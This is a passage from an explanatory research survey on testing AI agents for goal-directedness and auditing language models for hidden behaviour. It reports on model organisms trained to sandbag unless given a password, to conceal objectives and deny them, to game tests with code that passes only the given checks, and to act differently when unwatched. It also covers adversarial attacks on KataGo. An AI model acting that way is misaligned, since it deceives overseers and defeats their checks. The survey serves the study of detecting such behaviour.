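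In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. It could measure any block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Everitt and colleagues recorded each model's errors in a separate task that consisted only of estimating one block's height. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always picked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. Its average result over 10,000 simulations served as $R_c^*$. Other tasks involved planning two towers of equal height, or building them while random actions and irrelevant Wikipedia excerpts interfered.

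Most of the eight models tested from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure each several times, and continued without doing so. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a requested tower almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1.

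Newer models have since replaced all eight, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because those often made up the environment's responses. The scores are therefore weak evidence about current systems. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. The order was also similar, with a few exceptions, when the researchers measured how persistently each model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. A model's score on one task therefore helps somewhat to predict its behaviour on another, at least among block puzzles. Everitt and colleagues think that establishing the measure properly would take hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

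A low score could also reflect a competing goal. Developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short or to finish quickly, and repeated measuring conflicts with both. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it still did much worse than its abilities allowed. The method also assumes that models try their hardest on the separate ability tests. If a model deliberately did badly on those, $R_c^*$ would fall and the model's score would rise, so the measure could mislead testers about a kind of model that worries safety researchers.

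### Checking an agent's moves against its apparent beliefs

Predictions also fail when a system acts sensibly on a mistaken belief. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses probes to estimate what an agent believes, then checks whether its actions make sense given that belief. The agent, OpenAI's open-weight language model GPT-OSS-20B, had to move one square at a time through a text map to a goal square.

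The researchers first tested the agent on 300 random grids, with ten runs on each. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. The agent made fewer optimal moves in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which counts against rival explanations such as a habit of moving right.

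They then added a key to some grids. When the key opened a door that blocked the path, the agent reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In a third design, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. An agent pursuing only the goal square would have no reason to prefer either route, but this one collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It may have favoured that route for another reason, so the best comparison would be how often it took the same route with no key there. The researchers suspect that the model learned from descriptions of games to associate keys with progress. They also report that the key lowered the success rate from 75.5% to 71.4%, but with about 100 pairs of runs, a difference that small could easily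 be chance.

To estimate the agent's beliefs, they recorded its activations just before it began to reason and trained a small two-layer network to label each square as agent, goal, wall or open floor. The network labelled up to 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe in the same setting. The decoded maps were imprecise, often showing several neighbouring squares as the goal, but the most likely goal square was on average less than two steps from the true one.

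The decoded maps did not predict the agent's moves better than the true maps. Averaged over grid sizes, about 87% of its moves were optimal on the true grid and 82.5% on the decoded one. The researchers instead emphasize that 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded one. This would suggest that many mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

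That figure needs a baseline. Usually one or two of the four possible moves are optimal, so between a quarter and a half of the agent's mistakes might be optimal moves on a map with the goal in a random place. In the densest mazes, only 37.4% of the mistakes were optimal on the decoded maps. The researchers could check this by repeating the comparison with maps decoded from other grids. They also allowed up to ten possible positions for the agent and the goal, and more of the moves then counted as optimal. But a longer list of possible positions makes almost any move optimal for one of them. The scoring rule of MacDermott and colleagues would avoid this problem, because it requires a probability for each move, and a hypothesis that spreads probability over many moves scores little when the agent makes one of them.

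Interventions gave weak results too. When the researchers replaced the agent's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal had moved, its choices changed only if they did so in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Changing a single layer at the positions that the probes read had no effect. The probes may therefore have found information that the agent doesn't use in that form. After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded maps fell from 75% to 60%, while a separate probe's accuracy for the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. A goal probe validated before the reasoning starts may therefore not work afterwards.

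### Rajcic and Søgaard's objections

Rajcic and Søgaard raise several objections to measures like these. In one, the mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese, so every path is equally good and wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese perfectly. In another, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives 0 in both cases, whatever the mouse does. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues' formula is undefined in the grid without cheese, because random choices do as well as the best ones and the formula divides zero by zero.

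These results are reasonable if the score measures evidence. A grid without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese, so the tester needs another grid. MacDermott and colleagues interpret their measure this way and add that a lack of evidence does not mean a lack of goals.

Granularity is a harder problem, because testers can always describe a goal in more detail, whatever they rule out. Many purposes don't require a final description. Someone deciding whether to let an agent manage a customer database needs to know whether it would delete records to finish sooner. If two descriptions of its goal lead to the same prediction about that in every situation the agent will meet, that person doesn't need to choose between them. This holds only while those situations stay within the range the testers considered.

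The third objection applies when several agents interact. Suppose two mice are competing for cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. The other mouse may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Each mouse has to reason about the other's reasoning, and Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This matters especially for deception, because a liar's choices depend on what the liar expects the listener to conclude. A tester can avoid the problem by replacing one of the agents with a script, which then counts as part of the environment. The results will apply to partners that behave like the script but may not apply to those that adapt.

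Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to study goal-directed behaviour in realistic simulations with many agents, without assuming that the goals are inside the agents. They concede that such simulations could become outdated as people find new uses for AI agents, and that measures of goal-directedness can be useful tools if researchers state their assumptions. This leaves less disagreement than their title suggests. Once a tester has chosen the rival explanations and the situations, anyone can check which explanation predicts best. That choice is still a judgment, and a different one could change the result.

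### Predictions from concepts in chess and Go

Claims about concepts also imply predictions. If a vector in AlphaZero's network represents knight outposts, and AlphaZero uses it to choose moves, then strengthening it should help AlphaZero solve puzzles about outposts. The puzzle experiment by Schut and colleagues, in which shifting the activations towards a theme's vector could raise the number of puzzles that the network solved without search, tested this prediction on 100 positions for each theme. They replaced the activations $z$ of a layer with

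$$\tilde{z} = (1 - \alpha)\, z + \alpha \beta\, \frac{\lVert z \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}\, v$$

where $v$ is the concept vector, $\alpha$ determines the size of the change, and $\beta$ is a constant that they set to 0.01 after trying several values.

The formula makes this result harder to interpret because, at $\alpha = 0.5$, it halves the original activations and adds a vector only 1% as long as what remains. The halving alone might change which move the network prefers. A tester could check this by still halving the activations but replacing the added vector with a random one of the same length. Strengthening the outpost vector on puzzles about open files would test whether the vector just represents good play in general.

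The Go program KataGo shows that a wrong attribution can predict behaviour correctly for a long time. In Go, players capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and a group is alive if the opponent can't capture it. KataGo plays far better than any human, and its games fitted the assumption that it could tell living groups from dead ones. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and their collaborators trained another program specifically to beat it. This adversary led KataGo to form a closed ring of stones around a smaller enemy group, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo played as if the ring were safe until it was too late to save the stones, and lost almost every game. The adversary was otherwise so weak that human amateurs could beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player, learned the method and used it himself to beat leading Go programs.

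The claims "KataGo can tell which groups are alive" and "KataGo uses a shortcut that fails on rings" lead to the same predictions for nearly every position in normal play, so even millions of ordinary games could hardly distinguish them. Training the adversary was in effect an automated search for positions where the two predictions differ.

Repairing the weakness has proved difficult. KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training. Tom Tseng and others, including several of the original team, later tested this defence and two others: repeated training against new adversaries, and a different network design. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat every defended version, mostly with new variations on the ring. A program that passes the test that first exposed the weakness may therefore still have it in a slightly different form.

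### Correct predictions without an internal counterpart

An attributed concept or goal can also predict behaviour reliably when nothing inside the system corresponds to it. Dennett describes hearing the designer of a chess program complain that a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. An opponent who knows this can expect to gain time by chasing the queen around the board. But the program contains no rule or stored statement about moving the queen early. The habit results from other parts of the program working together. The discovered attacks that Smith and colleagues discuss are similar, because an opponent could learn to expect them.

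They also describe a more extreme case, a table that stores a reply to every possible prompt. Some of the replies might look like strategic deception, and an observer might predict them well by attributing beliefs and desires to the table. But a classifier that had learned where some of the lies were stored would have no way to find the rest. No real model works like this, because the table would have to be impossibly large.

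Accurate forecasts are therefore not evidence that there is anything for a probe to find, and they aren't refuted if the probe finds nothing. Whether the chess program really "thinks" that it should move its queen early depends on whether one takes the realist or the interpretive view of belief, but its opponent can exploit the habit on either view.

Successful prediction shows that an attribution forecasts behaviour better than the listed rivals in situations like those tested. Suppose a tester takes the situations the system will actually meet and randomly draws 100 in which the attribution and its rivals predict different behaviour. If the attribution is right in all 100, the tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate in such situations is below 3%. That limit does not apply if an opponent picks the situations, as KataGo's adversary did, or if the system can recognise a test.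 "Behaves well" and "behaves well when watched" predict the same behaviour whenever a model believes it is being watched, so a tester can separate them only when the model believes nobody is watching.

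## Training in a known behaviour and testing whether it is found

Behavioural predictions can favour one attribution over its rivals, but they can't show how much an investigation missed. If investigators examine an ordinary model and report nothing, the model may have no hidden behaviour, or it may have one that they failed to trigger. According to Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, this uncertainty is one of the two main problems with alignment audits, which are investigations of a model for hidden or unintended tendencies. Researchers get around it with an auditing game, in which they train a behaviour into a model so that they know the right answer. They then give this "model organism" to investigators who don't know what the behaviour is, and see whether the investigators find it.

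### Making and checking an implant

The makers first choose a behaviour and describe it precisely enough that somebody can later decide whether an investigator has named it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a public collection of 56 model organisms covering 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most replies, while others need a trigger. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, and another becomes sceptical of AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific legislation.

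The makers can train the behaviour in by demonstration. Sheshadri and colleagues told a Claude model to play PRISM-4, a fictional assistant with the behaviour, and recorded its conversations. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 3,000 of these conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, so that it would behave normally most of the time.

Researchers can also train a model on synthetic documents that describe the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues generated 40,000 documents for each behaviour, about fictional evaluations that had found the behaviour in a model called PRISM-4. The sample text used to guide the generation describes a made-up Oxford study of AI training and its follow-up studies. After training on such documents, Llama shows the behaviour they describe when a system prompt identifies it as PRISM-4.

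Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made it too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained them further not to admit it, using a milder and a stronger method. They combined 14 behaviours with two ways of training them in and two ways of discouraging admissions, which gave 56 models.

The makers next have to confirm that the behaviour appears. Sheshadri and colleagues put each model through 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour, and a language model scored the replies from 0 to 10. All 56 models exhibited their behaviour more strongly than untrained Llama did, but a model could do so and still exhibit it too rarely for an investigator to notice. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) checked 13 of the AuditBench models built on a smaller base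 model, Qwen3 14B, using criteria they had registered in advance. Only seven clearly exhibited the stated behaviour. If an investigator fails to find the behaviour in one of the other six, it may be because the training did not fully instil it.

Training can also add unintended behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts from their audits and found that in about a fifth of them the model had continued past the end of its reply and written the user's next message. Nearly all the affected transcripts came from models with the stronger training against admissions, and the cause was a mistake in the training data. A detector could have learned to recognise those models by this fault without detecting any of the 14 behaviours. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. In the worst-affected model, the share of test replies flagged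 for the fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

### Controls, blinding and a scoring rule

A model organism needs a control, ideally a model that went through the same kind of training without acquiring the behaviour. Kane and colleagues built five pairs of model organisms and controls from Qwen3-8B. In one pair, the model organism leaves out warnings about obvious dangers when the system prompt says that nobody reviews its replies, while the control always gives the warnings. They tried ten prompting techniques for drawing out hidden behaviour and sampled 100 replies from each model for each technique. Every technique produced the behaviour about as often in the controls as in the model organisms. An auditor who had tested only the model organisms might have concluded that the techniques exposed hidden behaviour.

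Kane and colleagues then trained a random 5% of each model's weights on blatant examples of the behaviour, and in all five pairs the model organism learned it faster than its control. When no clean model is available, a behaviour the model doesn't seem to have can serve as the control. Other researchers had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it didn't run. They had also looked for angry outbursts and recommendations of hard drugs, and found neither. Training 5% of the trainable weights produced 64% of the effect of full training for the false claims about running code, but had no effect for the other two behaviours. Kane and colleagues haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

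The investigators must not know which models are benign, and somebody has to fix the rule for winning before they start. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) met both conditions. Sandbagging means that a model conceals its true abilities. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. To prove that the ability was still there, the team had to show that each of these two models scored at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. The other three models were benign, although the team could give them odd but harmless habits. A second team had to identify the sandbaggers, and a referee enforced the rules. To win, the second team needed at least 90% credence that each sandbagger was sandbagging and at most 50% credence that each benign model was, with evidence that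 the referee found reasonably clear.

After 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, the investigators had judged one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three benign models. If the game had included only the two sandbaggers, the same verdicts would have been right for one of two. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they got two of the five right. Taylor and colleagues point out that one team and so few models can't provide reliable detection rates. They also tried further methods after the answers were known, and caution that success with these is weak evidence that the team could have identified the sandbaggers without knowing the answers.

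### Planting a preference in a chess network

Researchers could follow the same steps with a game-playing program. An AlphaZero-type network learns from the results of its games, so they could add a small bonus to the reward, for example whenever the network's king is well sheltered. Or they could train its value output on the result plus a chosen term from Stockfish's evaluation. The controls would be networks with the same design and amount of training but without the added bonus or term.

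To confirm that the preference had taken hold, they could measure how much the network's choice of moves favours the term. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) contains a suitable measure, which uses Stockfish 8's terms. In simplified form, if $c(s)$ is the value of a term in position $s$, and $s_a$ is the position after move $a$, the network's preference for the term is

$$\Delta c = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[c(s_a) - c(s)\right]$$

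where $\pi$ gives the network's move probabilities. The study calculated this for successive layers of a chess network and found that the late layers favoured safer play than the earlier ones. In a network with a planted preference for king safety, $\Delta c$ for that term should be clearly higher than in the controls on the same positions.

Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, released code for a small chess environment, for agents that learn by playing against themselves, and for detecting concepts in those agents. All of it is designed for groups without much computing power. They used it to study which concepts the agents learned on boards of different sizes. The same code could be used for an auditing game if the agents' reward were changed.

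A chess version would be easy to score. If the investigators had to pick the planted term from a list of 20, one random guess would be right 5% of the time, and ten different guesses would include the right term 50% of the time. Small networks also take little compute to train, so testers could train many of them and estimate detection and false-alarm rates reliably.

But training in a known behaviour would test detectors of goals better than detectors of strategic concepts. A network's makers can train it to prefer anything they can compute, but they can't compute initiative without first writing a formula for it. They would then know that the network was trained to value the formula, but not whether the formula captures initiative.

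### The hidden objective of 2025

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues described an auditing game with human investigators in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit systematic mistakes in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that has learned to predict how highly people would rate an answer. These mistakes let a language model earn high scores with answers that people don't want.

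Four teams investigated the model, and three of them found its concealed objective (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). This showed that blinded teams could uncover a concealed objective in at least one case, but four teams are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If they were a random sample of all possible teams, the 95% interval for that rate would run from about 19% to 99%, and it would apply only to this model. The game also included no benign models, so it couldn't measure how often the teams would have wrongly reported a concealed objective.

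Human teams can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer afterwards. Anthropic therefore gave it to AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. An agent with chat, interpretability tools and training-data search found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents often fixated on an early idea, and when the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The interpretability tools and training-data search were key to winning, but an outside auditor without the training data couldn't use the search. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on a hidden objective that its developers have never seen.

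### AuditBench

A single hidden objective can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with implanted behaviours for AuditBench. Their investigator agent was based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target model and write system prompts for it, and in most configurations it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the agent had to reduce its findings to at most ten guesses. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judged whether any guess captured the implanted behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times in each of 13 configurations, or 896 runs per configuration.

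| Configuration | What the agent could do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | Talk to the model and set system prompts | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | Have the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Have the model write the user's messages in many conversations | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Supply the opening words of many of the model's replies | 51.6% |
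| Petri transcripts | Read 50 test conversations that another auditing program had held with the model | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Compare normal replies with replies after adding an "honesty" vector to the activations | 22.3% |

"Scaffolded" means that an auxiliary model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and the tool returned all the results together. When the agent had to write its own inputs for the same three techniques, it succeeded in 34.5 to 35.0% of runs, slightly less often than with chat alone. None of the three best tools reads the model's activations.

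The agent's success varied widely between behaviours, which the averages do not show. With chat alone, it identified the models that care strongly about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but those that defer to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. With the Petri transcripts, the figures were 37 and 41. A tool with a lower average may therefore be worth adding for the behaviours it reveals.

These differences also make the averages less precise. If all 896 runs were independent, the standard error for chat alone would be 1.6 percentage points. But repeated runs on one model mostly measure how consistent the agent is, and a new behaviour may be much easier or harder to find than these 14. If success rates differed between behaviours with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error for behaviours in general would be about 8 points. The best tools' lead over honesty steering is large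 enough to take seriously, but the difference between chat alone and the Petri transcripts may not hold for another set of behaviours.

### From evidence to a correct answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. A judge that knew the hidden behaviour decided whether each tool's output would have pointed an auditor towards that behaviour. Several tools that did well on this test didn't help the agent, a difference the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

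The agent never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Under honesty steering, models often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent followed up these false leads. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model themselves only about a third as often as agents with chat alone.

In other runs the agent had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model writes code that only passes the given tests when it can't solve a programming problem. A sparse autoencoder turned up features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes much peppier as a conversation continues. The Petri summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. A judge that already knows the behaviour can see how such clues fit,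 but the agent has to work out the behaviour itself. Checking whether a detector's output is consistent with a known behaviour will therefore tend to overestimate how much the detector helps an investigator who doesn't know the behaviour.

In some cases a tool did help. For one version of the model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. However, this was one of 12 models on which the researchers had tuned their tools, including the filter that selected which autoencoder features to show the agent. The improvement might be smaller on a model not used for tuning. The agent also succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two scaffolded tools, so it didn't need access to the model's activations.

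### Ten guesses and a model judge

A success rate of 35.5% is hard to interpret without knowing how often an investigator would succeed by guessing. If each guess had a 3% chance of matching the hidden behaviour by luck, and the guesses were independent, at least one of ten would match with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.03)^{10} \approx 0.26$$

If each of ten independent guesses had a 5% chance of being right, the chance of at least one correct guess would be 40%. The true chance per guess is unknown, but anyone worried about AI might list several of the 14 behaviours, such as flattery, self-promotion, made-up citations and encouraging emotional attachment. If a fixed list of ten guesses covered four of the 14, an investigator who submitted it every time would score 29% without talking to any model.

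Some evidence suggests that luck played a smaller part. The judge had instructions to reject vague guesses. The agent had ten guesses in every configuration, so the number of guesses can't explain why scaffolded text completion did 22.5 points better than chat alone. With honesty steering, the agent succeeded in only 22.3% of runs, so lucky guesses probably account for no more than about that share, unless the false leads displaced guesses it would otherwise have made. The comparisons between tools are therefore more trustworthy than the success rates.

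Sheshadri and colleagues could use their existing runs to estimate how often guesses match a behaviour by luck. They could ask the judge whether each list of guesses matches any of the other 13 behaviours. Some behaviours overlap, such as flattering users and deferring to them, so a few matches would be reasonable. Frequent matches between unrelated behaviours would show that the guesses are too broad or the judge too lenient. They could also have people grade a sample of the lists. Claude models played PRISM-4 in the demonstrations, investigated the trained models and judged the guesses, so they may interpret a description in the same way even where a person would disagree.

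AuditBench reports no audits of clean models. It tells the agent that the model's makers have planted a behaviour, and encourages it to submit close to the maximum of ten guesses if the evidence supports them. An agent with those instructions would probably report a planted behaviour in a clean model too. A successful run can include nine wrong guesses, although some of them may describe real habits that Llama had before the extra training. The results therefore show which tools help an agent identify a behaviour it has been told exists, but an auditor of an ordinary model also has to decide whether there is anything to find.

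Another of Anthropic's agents received a description of a behaviour and had to build an evaluation that separated models with the behaviour from models without it. It succeeded in 88% of runs. This is a better test of false alarms because it includes models without the behaviour, but the agent knew what to look for.

### The same behaviours after different training

AuditBench includes four versions of each behaviour, each trained in differently, so its results show how much the agent's success depends on the training method. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned the behaviour from documents and had the milder training against admitting it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. Both groups used the same base model and list of behaviours.

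The ranking of the tools also changed. Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% in the first group, perhaps because continuing a text resembles the training on documents. In the second group, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and most did worse. A tester who had built only the first group would have recommended a tool of almost no use on the second.

The demonstrations also left traces that made detection easier. When asked to write a user's message, the model that favours Anthropic researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, like users in its training conversations, and this is how one of the scaffolded tools exposed it. A model that acquired the same favouritism in some other way might never write such a message.

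A detector's success in an auditing game therefore shows only that it can find a particular behaviour, trained into a particular model in a particular way. The 86.6% success rate is for 14 behaviours that researchers wrote into documents and trained into Llama 3.3 70B, with an investigator that knew there was something to find. It can't be used to estimate how often the same tool would find a goal that a model had picked up in ordinary training.

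## Checking that the trained-in behaviour is the intended one and resembles a natural one

Scores from an auditing game measure accuracy only if the makers have labelled their models correctly. Makers know what they rewarded or demonstrated, but training can produce a different goal that leads to the same behaviour in the training examples. Even if the label is correct, a deliberately trained-in goal may be easier or harder to find than one a model picks up in ordinary training.

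### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents that were rewarded only for collecting the coin. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

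A tester who labelled such an agent from its reward would have written "wants the coin". They would then have marked a detector wrong for reporting "wants to go right", even though that label describes the agent's behaviour much better.

Measuring how often an agent gets the coin can fail to show that it learned the wrong goal. An agent trained in the same way for *CoinRun* (2023) got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin's position was random, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from having partly learned to seek the coin.

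Another goal, such as "go to the tall wall at the end", could also explain behaviour that looks like "go right". To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and kept moving right every time.

These agents have an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward, much like AlphaZero's policy and value. The critic's estimate was far higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. In the levels with the passable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent stood just in front of the wall. A detector based on the critic would therefore report "reach the wall" and one based on the moves would report "go right", but neither is the goal the researchers rewarded.

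More varied training can fix the problem, but the amount needed differs between tasks. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agents. In a separate replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. In a maze game, however, agents trained to find cheese near the top right corner kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese's possible positions covered quite a large area.

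Sometimes the training is consistent with more than one goal. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, which fitted seeking yellow things and seeking diagonal lines equally well. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

The chess network with a planted bonus for a sheltered king would need a similar test. The network might learn to castle early, because castling usually shelters the king. Its makers could check this with positions in which castling exposes the king.

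If a model fails such a test, its makers need to know whether it has a different goal or has just lost its way. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes. If the explanations start out equally likely, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

where $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability of the path averaged over many possible goals, and $p_{\text{dev}}$ is its probability averaged over fixed policies that have no goal. In a small grid world, an agent that went to the goal's old position scored 0.9999. One that had memorised a single route, and got stuck when it started somewhere else, scored 0.07. A high score is evidence of some goal, though not necessarily the intended one, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

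### Verifying an implanted belief

A model can deceive only by contradicting something it believes, so researchers would like to implant a known belief in a language model and build their tests on it. Smith and colleagues initially hoped that this would avoid the need to establish what a model believes, but they concluded that it doesn't. Training on demonstrations changes what a model does but may not change what it believes. Training on synthetic documents might change its beliefs, but researchers can find out only by questioning the model in varied contexts, as they would with any other model. An implanted belief may also be a role that the model plays only in some contexts.

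Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) carried out a thorough check of this kind in *Believe It or Not*. They implanted 24 false facts, ranging from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, in Llama 3.3 70B. They compared a persuasive system prompt, direct edits to the model's weights, and training on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

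The researchers first tested whether the model used an implanted claim when the prompt didn't mention it. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked for smart-oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. They then challenged the claim by telling the model that its recent training had included something false, asking it to find the error in a text that assumed the claim was true, and having another model argue against the claim over four turns. They also checked whether the activations for an implanted claim resembled those for true statements.

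Prompted models used the facts in related tasks but often gave them up when challenged, so testing only the related tasks would have made prompting look successful. Direct edits did badly throughout. Models trained on documents usually kept the belief, and some tried to convince their opponent.

The exceptions were facts that contradict basic knowledge. The gravity model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. No single label fits this model, so a detector could be right to report belief during the physics problem and disbelief during the criticism. A tester with one label for the model would count one of those reports as a mistake.

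The scores may also overstate how firm the beliefs are. The judge skipped answers that didn't clearly favour the true or the false version, so a model that often favoured neither could still score highly on its remaining answers.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested a compromise, training a model to accept any facts inside a special tag in its prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the beliefs resisted pushback less well than those from training on documents about one fact. Part of the difference may be due to the amount of text, as the tag method used 200 to 500 documents per fact and the single-fact models used 10,000.

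Checking a trained-in behaviour is harder when researchers also train the model to hide it, as they did for AuditBench. A model that denies holding a belief may have learned to conceal it, or may never have acquired it. Smith and colleagues suggest using beliefs that affect more than what the model says. For example, other researchers trained models to believe that the user is a particular gender but not to reveal this, and the belief still changed how the models behaved.

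### Traces of narrow training

A correctly labelled implant may still be easy to find because of how it got there. Makers usually fine-tune a finished model on thousands of examples about one subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this changes a model's activations even on text about something else. They ran 10,000 samples of unrelated text through the model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

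$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ h_j^{\text{ft}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x_i) \right]$$

Here $h_j$ is the activation at token $j$ in the middle layer, $x_i$ is a text sample, and $N$ is 10,000.

They then translated this average difference into words. One model had picked up a preference for cats from training only on number sequences, and the top words for its difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about a cat coffee.

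Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An investigator agent that received these readings and could put five prompts to the model identified the broad subject of the training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but no readings. Specific details were harder to find. The agent with readings earned one of the top two grades for them in 30% of cases, and the agent without readings did so in 1%. A tool that does well on such models may therefore be detecting the subject of the training data rather than what the model learned to do.

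The traces appear to be a form of overfitting. When Minder and colleagues removed the part of the activations along the average difference, the models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning text, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text.

The most relevant result for natural goals is that broad training, such as the kind that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, left few or no traces. If a goal arose during such training, this method might have no traces to detect.

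Adding ordinary text to the training data weakened the traces, even when it was only a tenth the amount of the fine-tuning text. With equal amounts, no agent averaged above the grade for naming the broad subject. However, the smallest Llama model also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the decline.

### The Model Organism Lottery

Separating these causes requires models that show a behaviour equally often but learned it in different ways. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 such models from two base models with about a billion parameters each. The behaviours were harmless: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions.

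The researchers trained each behaviour into models using seven methods. Six of these added extra training on demonstrations, on synthetic documents, or by direct preference optimisation (DPO), each with and without unrelated data. DPO trains a model to favour one answer over another. For the seventh method, the researchers reran the DPO stage of a base model's original training after changing part of the data to fit the behaviour. This "integrated" method is closer to how such a behaviour might arise by accident.

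They adjusted the training until, with a few exceptions, the models trained for each behaviour showed it at a rate within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's rate. On unrelated prompts, the models showed the behaviour 0.14% of the time on average, and never more than 1%.

The researchers also used distillation, training 96 "student" models on the answers of "teacher" models that already had a behaviour. Each student had a different base model from its teacher. The table shows how often an investigator could identify the behaviour using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

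| Models | Average success with the oracle |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all methods | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, integrated DPO | 10.8% |
| Students, all directly trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
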